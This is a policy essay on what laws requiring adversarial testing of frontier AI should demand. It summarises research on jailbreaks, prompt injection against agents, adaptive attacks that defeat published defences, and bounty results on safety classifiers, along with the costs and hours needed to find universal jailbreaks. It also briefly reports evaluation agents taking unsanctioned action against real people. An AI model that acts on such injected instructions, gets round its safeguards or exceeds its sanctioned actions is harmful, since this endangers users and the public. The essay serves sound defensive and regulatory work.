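# What mandatory adversarial testing and disclosure rules for frontier AI should require

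## What adversarial tests measure and what a law can ask for

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means trying to make an AI system, or the company running it, fail in the way an attacker would want. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) attack their own systems before release and hire outsiders to do the same. They publish some of the results in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. The European Union, China and several US states now require some of this testing and disclosure by law. Each uses its own criteria for which models and companies are covered, based on computing power, revenue or capability. Legislators are also considering stronger bills.

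A law that only orders companies to "red-team" their models lets them decide how thoroughly to test. One company could have two employees type forbidden questions into a chat window for an afternoon, while another could pay specialists to try to break its filters for two months. Both might truthfully report that no attack succeeded, but the second report would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

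### Three targets

The most familiar tests try to defeat a model's safeguards against misuse. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons, so an attacker who has found one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

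Prompt injection targets the user of an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The agent reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and a stranger can hide instructions in them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes injection from jailbreaking by whose intentions the attack defeats. A jailbreak works against the model's designer, while an injection works against the agent's user, typically to extract private data, delete files or send emails in the user's name. Good results on jailbreak tests are therefore weak evidence of resistance to injection, since an agent that refuses every request for help making nerve gas may still follow a hidden instruction to forward its user's emails.

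The developer's own security is another separate target for testing. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it and remove its safeguards, so jailbreak results become irrelevant if the weights are stolen. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Security also includes containment, the technical barriers that keep a model under test from reaching systems it shouldn't. Containment can fail during an outside evaluator's tests too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

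Official texts disagree on whether to treat misuse safeguards and protection against model theft together. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, cover misuse safeguards and explicitly exclude protection against model theft. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate, groups model theft with attacks on a model's safety mechanisms as security vulnerabilities. Either scope is defensible, but a company can fully comply with a rule that covers only misuse safeguards and still have weights that a competent thief could copy.

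### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Tests of what a model can do differ from tests of whether its safeguards work, though people outside the field often confuse the two. A capability test might measure whether a model can plan the steps of a cyberattack. Testers usually try to remove refusals for this, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to. A safeguard test leaves the model's protections in place and measures whether an attacker can still get the dangerous help.

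Developers use capability tests and safeguard tests in sequence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. METR found that every policy in its original 2024 review relied on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon. Below the threshold, a broken safeguard matters less because the model has little dangerous capability to expose. Above it, safety depends on how well the safeguards withstand attack.

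Weak effort in either kind of test favours the developer. A half-hearted capability test makes a model look harmless, and a half-hearted attack makes its safeguards look strong. The effect can be large. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured capability and how fast the whole field seems to be moving. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reports that current practice readily shows that a model can do something, but seldom shows with any statistical rigour that it cannot. Their reanalysis of published evaluations found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

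### Threat models and adaptive attackers

Testers need a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what knowledge, access, time and money they have, and what they want. One might describe a biology graduate with a paid account and a month to spare who wants usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Another might describe a thief who can post text on a public website and wants the passwords of people whose AI agents read it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea in three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of goals from which the testers draw, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

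Adversarial tests vary most in how much access the attacker has to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with "white-box" access sees the model's parameters and internal states and can compute how a small change in the input would alter the output. At the next level, the attacker sees only outputs, including the scores the model assigned to possible next words, which show how close an attempt came. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text, as an ordinary customer does.

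People disagree about how much money and time a test should assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources, as is normal in security research, because they want to find out whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken by a day's work on a cluster of rented processors does not offer real security. A regulator may care more about which attackers a safeguard stops. One that turns ten minutes' work into three weeks' will stop many people, though not an intelligence service. In its principles, the AI Security Institute asks developers to state which threat actors their safeguards are meant to stop. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell whether a failed attack was a demanding test of the safeguard.

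A tester fixes a static attack in advance, usually by taking prompts from a public collection, and does not change it in response to the target. An attacker revises an adaptive attack against the particular defence until it works or the budget runs out. Static tests are cheap and repeatable, and every company can run the same one, so they appeal to people drafting rules. But developers can tune a defence to them. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, reports that defences optimised for fixed attacks often degrade against adaptive or unfamiliar ones, and recommends adaptive red teaming before deployment for high-risk systems.

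### The attack success rate

Most results are reported as a single percentage, the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is usually the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and a tester may have made one attempt at each goal or several hundred. In one comparison they cite, Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method, but their attack could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

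The grading rule can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in several ways. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the grader only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% of the time when another AI model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 selected answers were translations of the request back into English, which weren't refusals but gave no harmful information.

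Even a sensible grader makes mistakes, and their effect is easy to write down. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different results. Both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but its errors lower the reported rate to 46% for one and raise it to 60% for the other. Grader errors also matter at the low rates a strict law would require. If the true rate is zero and the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the reported rate is 2%, and a developer with excellent safeguards would fail a 1% pass mark solely because of grader error.

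The test prompts also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate the usage policy the prompts were meant to test.

### Repeated attempts

Real attackers try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that attempts are independent, so that earlier failures do not change later chances. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

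1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one works. An attacker with a script can make that many attempts in an evening, so even a low success rate per attempt can make a break-in likely.

If a law required only the one-attempt rate, the regulator could not compute the other rates from it, because p differs between scenarios and an average hides those differences. For example, one model might have a 1% weakness in every scenario, while another has a 10% weakness in a tenth of scenarios and none in the others. A one-attempt test gives 1% for both.

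| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 1% | A tenth of scenarios at 10%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

After a hundred attempts, attacks on the second model have succeeded in almost every scenario where they can, and further effort gains nothing. The two models also need different fixes, because the second has a vulnerability that its developer can find and close.

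Measurements on real models show the same thing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Each request taken alone followed the formula, but the average over all of them mostly did not. The average success rate rose much more slowly, with its negative logarithm shrinking roughly as a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants that differ from model to model. This happened because enough requests had such a tiny chance of success that they still failed after thousands of attempts, which kept the average down. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how much randomness a Llama 2 model used in choosing its words. Success on one try stayed near 20% at most settings, while success within 49 tries rose as the randomness increased.

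If attempts are independent, putting the average rate into the formula can only overstate the danger, because for a given average the danger is greatest when the rate is the same in every case. But attempts by a person who learns from each refusal are not independent, and the real curve may run above or below the formula. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure. Against two of the targets, more than half of that attack's successes came at the first step, and little was gained after the third.

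A test that tries each request only once can also miss harmful behavior entirely. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests in plain words, without a jailbreak, and their stricter grader counted no successes on the first try. When they repeated each request a hundred times, it counted at least one success for half of them. The true figure is probably lower than half, though still above zero, because some of the outputs were incoherent and picking the best of a hundred answers gives a grader a hundred chances to err. Llama 2 is also an old and small model.

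The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the same OpenAI model. The one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. To save money, they also used a hundred attempts per request to estimate how the chances of success vary between requests, then projected the success rate at a thousand attempts. Their projections missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. That is accurate enough to be useful for automated attacks that repeat independently, as the method assumes, but the method doesn't help with an expert who changes approach halfway through. So developers have to measure the success rate at several stated numbers of attempts. If they also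 keep the count of successes for each scenario, others can check which scenarios the model is weak in.

### What a clean result proves

Testers often find nothing. By the statistical rule of three, if an event did not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is the rate p at which n trials would all be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n. If 300 independent attacks all fail, for example, the success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

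Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for judging drug safety, describes it as the preferred method in regulatory guidance for estimating how common a side effect might be when no trial participant had it. AI companies could adopt the practice with almost no extra work because they already have the numbers, but they rarely publish them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine company disclosures and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

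Kaur's example is a run with no failures on a public set of 520 harmful prompts, which puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. That bound is informative about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass this test 59% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a model that fails once in ten thousand, it takes about 30,000.

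The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Test sets often contain many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Adaptive attacks reduce the effective number of trials drastically. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial because the messages form a single campaign. After ten failed campaigns, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% by the exact version of the calculation.

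Kaur shows that skilled people can provide as much evidence of safety as a large automated test set. If a team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptably safe one only once in ten, a single failed campaign by that team multiplies the odds that the model is acceptably safe by nine. By Kaur's reckoning, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if the question were whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. But somebody must first measure how often the team succeeds by having it attack a model with a known weakness, and companies almost never report such a check.

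Most importantly, the bound covers only attacks of the kind the testers sampled. Three hundred failed attempts in English put no bound on how often attempts in Zulu succeed. In a drug trial, future patients will resemble the participants, and no one is searching for the patient whom the drug will harm. Attackers, however, search for attacks that the testers did not try. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report an "observed rate" and reserve the word "probability" for figures calibrated against real use.

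### Three questions and four duties

Any testing regime can be understood by what the testers attack and how hard they try. A description of the regime should include the target, the threat model, the number of attempts and the grading rule.

The results of adversarial testing depend partly on who does it and with what access. A developer knows its own system best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside firm depends on the developer for its contract, while a government body or an academic group may be more independent but see much less of the system. The AI Security Institute advises developers to use third parties either to gather evidence or to assess the evidence the developer gathered. How much those outsiders can find depends on their access. A tester who has only the customer's chat window cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of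 it, and so cannot say which would fail next.

A single document is unlikely to serve everyone who needs the test results. The public can use them to compare companies and press those that lag behind to improve. A regulator can act on details too dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that still works. Business customers need to know how often an agent obeys injected instructions before they connect it to their email, and other developers need warning of attacks that may work on their models too. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a redacted version, which leaves open who decides what to redact.

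A law can impose four kinds of duty. A duty to test requires a company to run attacks, but doesn't by itself let anyone check how well the company ran them. A duty to document adds a record of methods and results that an authority can demand later, perhaps after an accident. A duty to disclose requires the company to share some of that record without being asked. Under all three, the company can still release a model that did badly. Only a duty to meet a pass mark makes release depend on the result. It is the hardest to write because the law must specify the attacks, the attempts allowed and the grader, or each company can pick the easiest combination. If the specified attacks are public, they become a static test that developers can train against. The rule must also set the number of trials, because no successful attack in 30 independent trials indicates a success rate below about 10%, while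 none in 3,000 indicates a rate below about 0.1%.

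## Defences retested by attackers who adapt

The inventors of a new defence usually test it themselves, against attacks that others have already published. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported testing twelve such defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

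### Twelve published defences

Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds an instruction automatically optimised against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks in the model's input or output. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

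Every attack was a repeated cycle of proposing inputs, scoring how close they came to succeeding, and revising the best ones. The team had three automated methods as well as human attackers, and chose whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence. In the automated method they used most, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The team checked successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes scored highly without succeeding.

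Seven of the defences can be compared on one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of office and travel tasks in which some of what the agent reads contains planted instructions. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed with the defence on.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
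|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, and the adaptive search still beat them most of the time. The queries column is more damning. PIGuard did best, and it raised the attacker's typical work from 13 queries to 46, while nearly halving the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish. (The medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded.)

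The other five defences did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, and the team's adaptive search reached 96%. The team's attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's inventors had reported almost no missed attacks, but the team got past it in every case. These figures can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the team mostly kept each inventor's own test and the tests differ.

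The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even with no added defence, while the adaptive search had a 75% success rate. Anyone who added a useless filter to that model could therefore have reported a perfect score on the fixed test. Many developers had also used known attacks to build their defences.

Frontier developers have since blocked many of the old attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, which covered 7,826 harmful requests, found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working on both models, and that most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. If a law had required only the fixed part of that test, both models would have shown almost no failures.

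The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, where MELON defended a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% worked.

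Some defences against prompt injection do work. Nasr and colleagues left out those that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside material, because attacks on these would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of task, so companies can't simply adopt the design everywhere.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published results for several generations of a defence called Constitutional Classifiers and has paid outsiders to attack it. The classifiers are language models that screen what users send and what the main model writes, and they can cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

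*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype defence that people attacked and a later version that had been tested only with automated attacks. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype. About 183 took an active part over two months. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

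Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers, though nine contained more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could hardly have released it.

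The later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them.

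The thousands of hours and the 0.38% appear close together in the paper's abstract, so a hurried reader could easily think both figures describe the same system. A disclosure rule should require developers to say which version each figure belongs to.

The test also had weaknesses outside the filters. One report seemed to succeed completely, but it benefited from an installation error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Many of the best scores came from tailoring answers to the automatic grader, so those scores probably overstate how useful the answers were.

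Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, because one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this target on the grounds that a novice building a weapon needs reliable answers at nearly every step. Reporting the number of questions answered is useful on either view. It also shows how much the choice of questions matters, since attackers got an answer to the hardest of the ten in four reports and to the easiest in more than thirty.

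In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by filters to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a criminal wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the first signs of a break.

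The public challenge took roughly as many hours as the earlier bounty but had a different outcome. The questions and the feedback had both changed, so a regulator can learn rather little from total hours alone.

In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could fool the older filters because these judged a user's message and the model's answer separately. The replacement judges them together. To save money, the production version first runs a very cheap check on the model's internal activity and sends only the suspicious traffic, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier.

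In the table, a serious break is any attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Joint filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
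| Two-stage joint filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Four of the jailbreaks against the older filters got answers to all eight questions, and they took 27 hours on average to develop. Only one did so against the joint filter, and it took 100 hours. Bounty hunters found no such jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and was not universal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

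The last row is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the production version had been as easy to break as the older filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious breaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but human attackers' attempts are not. The guarded model, some of the questions and the payment scheme also changed between versions. The fall in refusals and computing overhead since 2025 is much better established than the fall in breaks.

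In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute tracks how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart, which the experts attacked to get help with biological misuse. The first took ten minutes, because the experts could use a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, and the experts had to invent a new attack. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

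Progress has been patchy. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, says it took about five hours to break one model's defences for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, and general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

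Safeguards against cyber misuse remained easier to bypass than these biology figures might suggest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

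The system card for OpenAI's next model, *GPT-5.6*, reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the card, the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks it knew of, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

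*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of a successful attack. It found no universal jailbreak in the same model, but it excluded attacks that adapt to the target.

A report of expert time should also state how much computing the team used, because much of the work can be automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team sending a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. Two teams could each report six hours of expert time even if one used a thousand times as much computing as the other.

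### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak that gets past a filter by making the model read and write in a contorted form can also make its answers wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left little of the model's ability on these questions.

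A developer can't count on that loss. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information it extracts with universal jailbreaks is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. Penligent reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also didn't seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests. These results are compatible because attackers can discard a jailbreak that makes the answers worse and look for a better one. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between their two attacks worrying for this reason.

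Testers should run a capability test using any jailbreak they find and report the score beside the model's normal one. The comparison shows how much the jailbreak degrades the model's answers. Without it, a developer could dismiss a serious jailbreak as producing nonsense, and a tester could exaggerate the danger of one that does.

### What a rule would have to specify

Attackers should know how the defence works. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without information about the defence, and 95% with the details. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers this information too. Anthropic described its system's design to participants in its 2025 bounty, and a regulator could require confidentiality if companies worry about leaks.

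The rule also needs to set minimum resources for attackers and require a record of what they actually used. Both should cover the number of people, their hours, their queries and computing, and the feedback they get. If Anthropic's public challenge had ended after five days, the company could truthfully have announced that no one had passed all eight levels. A 40-hour test would probably have missed the jailbreak of the joint filter, which took 100 hours. Rewards also matter. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more detailed one.

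Testing should include both skilled people and automated attacks. People broke defences in scenarios where automated search failed, while machines can make far more attempts than a person could. An open contest isn't a substitute for experts, since experts broke the two-stage filter after bounty hunters had failed to find a universal jailbreak.

The result should include the effort needed to break the safeguard as well as the attack success rate. For a named field, such as biological weapons, this would be the expert time and computing used before testers find the first universal jailbreak. If they find none, the total they used is a lower bound, since the safeguard might have failed with another hour of work. The rule would have to define how many questions a jailbreak must answer, and how well. Several teams should work separately, because one team's time depends so heavily on luck and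 skill that a difference between six hours and seven isn't meaningful.

Developers would also have to publish how often the same system refuses harmless requests. Without that figure, they could most easily look secure by refusing too much, as Anthropic's prototype did when it turned away nearly half of all user traffic. Testers need the version that customers will get, including its installation errors. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker may need only ten minutes, so earlier test results are out of date. A major fix or a public break should therefore trigger a new test.

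### If every defence can be broken

Developers could object that a mandatory test would be impossible to pass because any safeguard will fail under unlimited effort. The evidence supports their claim about safeguards, and the objection is a good argument against any rule under which a single jailbreak means failure.

The US government came close to applying such a rule in June 2026. It restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of the model's June 9 release and lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the trigger as an alleged jailbreak limited to a narrow area of cyber misuse. If regulators applied that standard consistently, they would have to withdraw every model in which the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak.

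A test based on effort doesn't have this problem, because it measures how much work a safeguard withstands, and developers have shown that they can increase that amount. Making attacks take longer deters casual attackers and gives the developer more chances to notice the rest. Participants in the production test of Anthropic's filters averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so a 30-hour attack at that pace would involve about 3,400. A company that watches for accounts that repeatedly set off its filters could ban the attacker long before the end, although a careful attacker would spread the work over many accounts. The UK institute adds that even a temporary barrier gives society time to prepare before dangerous uses become cheap and widely available.

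The reply works only if the required effort is high enough to matter, and current figures aren't reassuring. Six hours is less than a day's work for one expert, who can then give the result to people with no skill. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its staff to develop an attack, but its published figures are for experts. Until someone measures how long novices take, legislators have little basis for choosing a minimum number of hours. Requiring developers to report the effort, measured under fixed test conditions, would be a sensible first step and would supply the data for setting a minimum later.

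## An independent comparison of safeguards across companies

Companies that test their own safeguards choose their own attacks, questions and graders, so their results are not comparable across companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a comparison that avoids this problem. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and FAR.AI ranked the models on a public AI Security Leaderboard. FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard, a set of known attacks that every frontier model should withstand.

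### How the test works

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

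The team tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions that would be dangerous no matter who asked them, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. A jailbroken open-weight model drafted most of the 360 requests, and outside specialists reviewed the technical questions.

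Running every combination on every request would have taken more than two million conversations with the four models, so the team filtered the combinations in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and field.

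The team also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. The jailbreaks therefore accounted for almost all of the harmful help the models gave in the main test.

### Two weak models and two strong ones

The table counts each jailbreak once, even if it was universal in several fields.

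| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as random search, only more effectively. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five fields, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A regulator with little money could therefore use random search to learn a good deal about where a weak model needs work.

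Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. The two weaker models had filters that blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered, but none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Google and SpaceXAI evidently knew how to build such filters and had concentrated them on biology. Filters don't fully explain the lack of universal jailbreaks, because GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked hardly any of the plain chemical requests, and no chemical jailbreak was universal against it either.

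### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the amount FAR.AI spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on a trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four work, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. The expected cost is

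price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy.

Each candidate takes 8 + 95s attempts on average, where s is the share of candidates that survive the first eight requests. The number of candidates tried falls as working jailbreaks become more common. Redundancy is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all distinct, and it rises as they overlap, because a cluster of near-copies is harder to find by chance than the same number of distinct ones.

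Suppose an attempt costs two cents, a tenth of candidates survive the first screen, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates on average, which costs $17.50. If redundancy is 2, the cost doubles to $35.

With FAR.AI's actual data, the model gives these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
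|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

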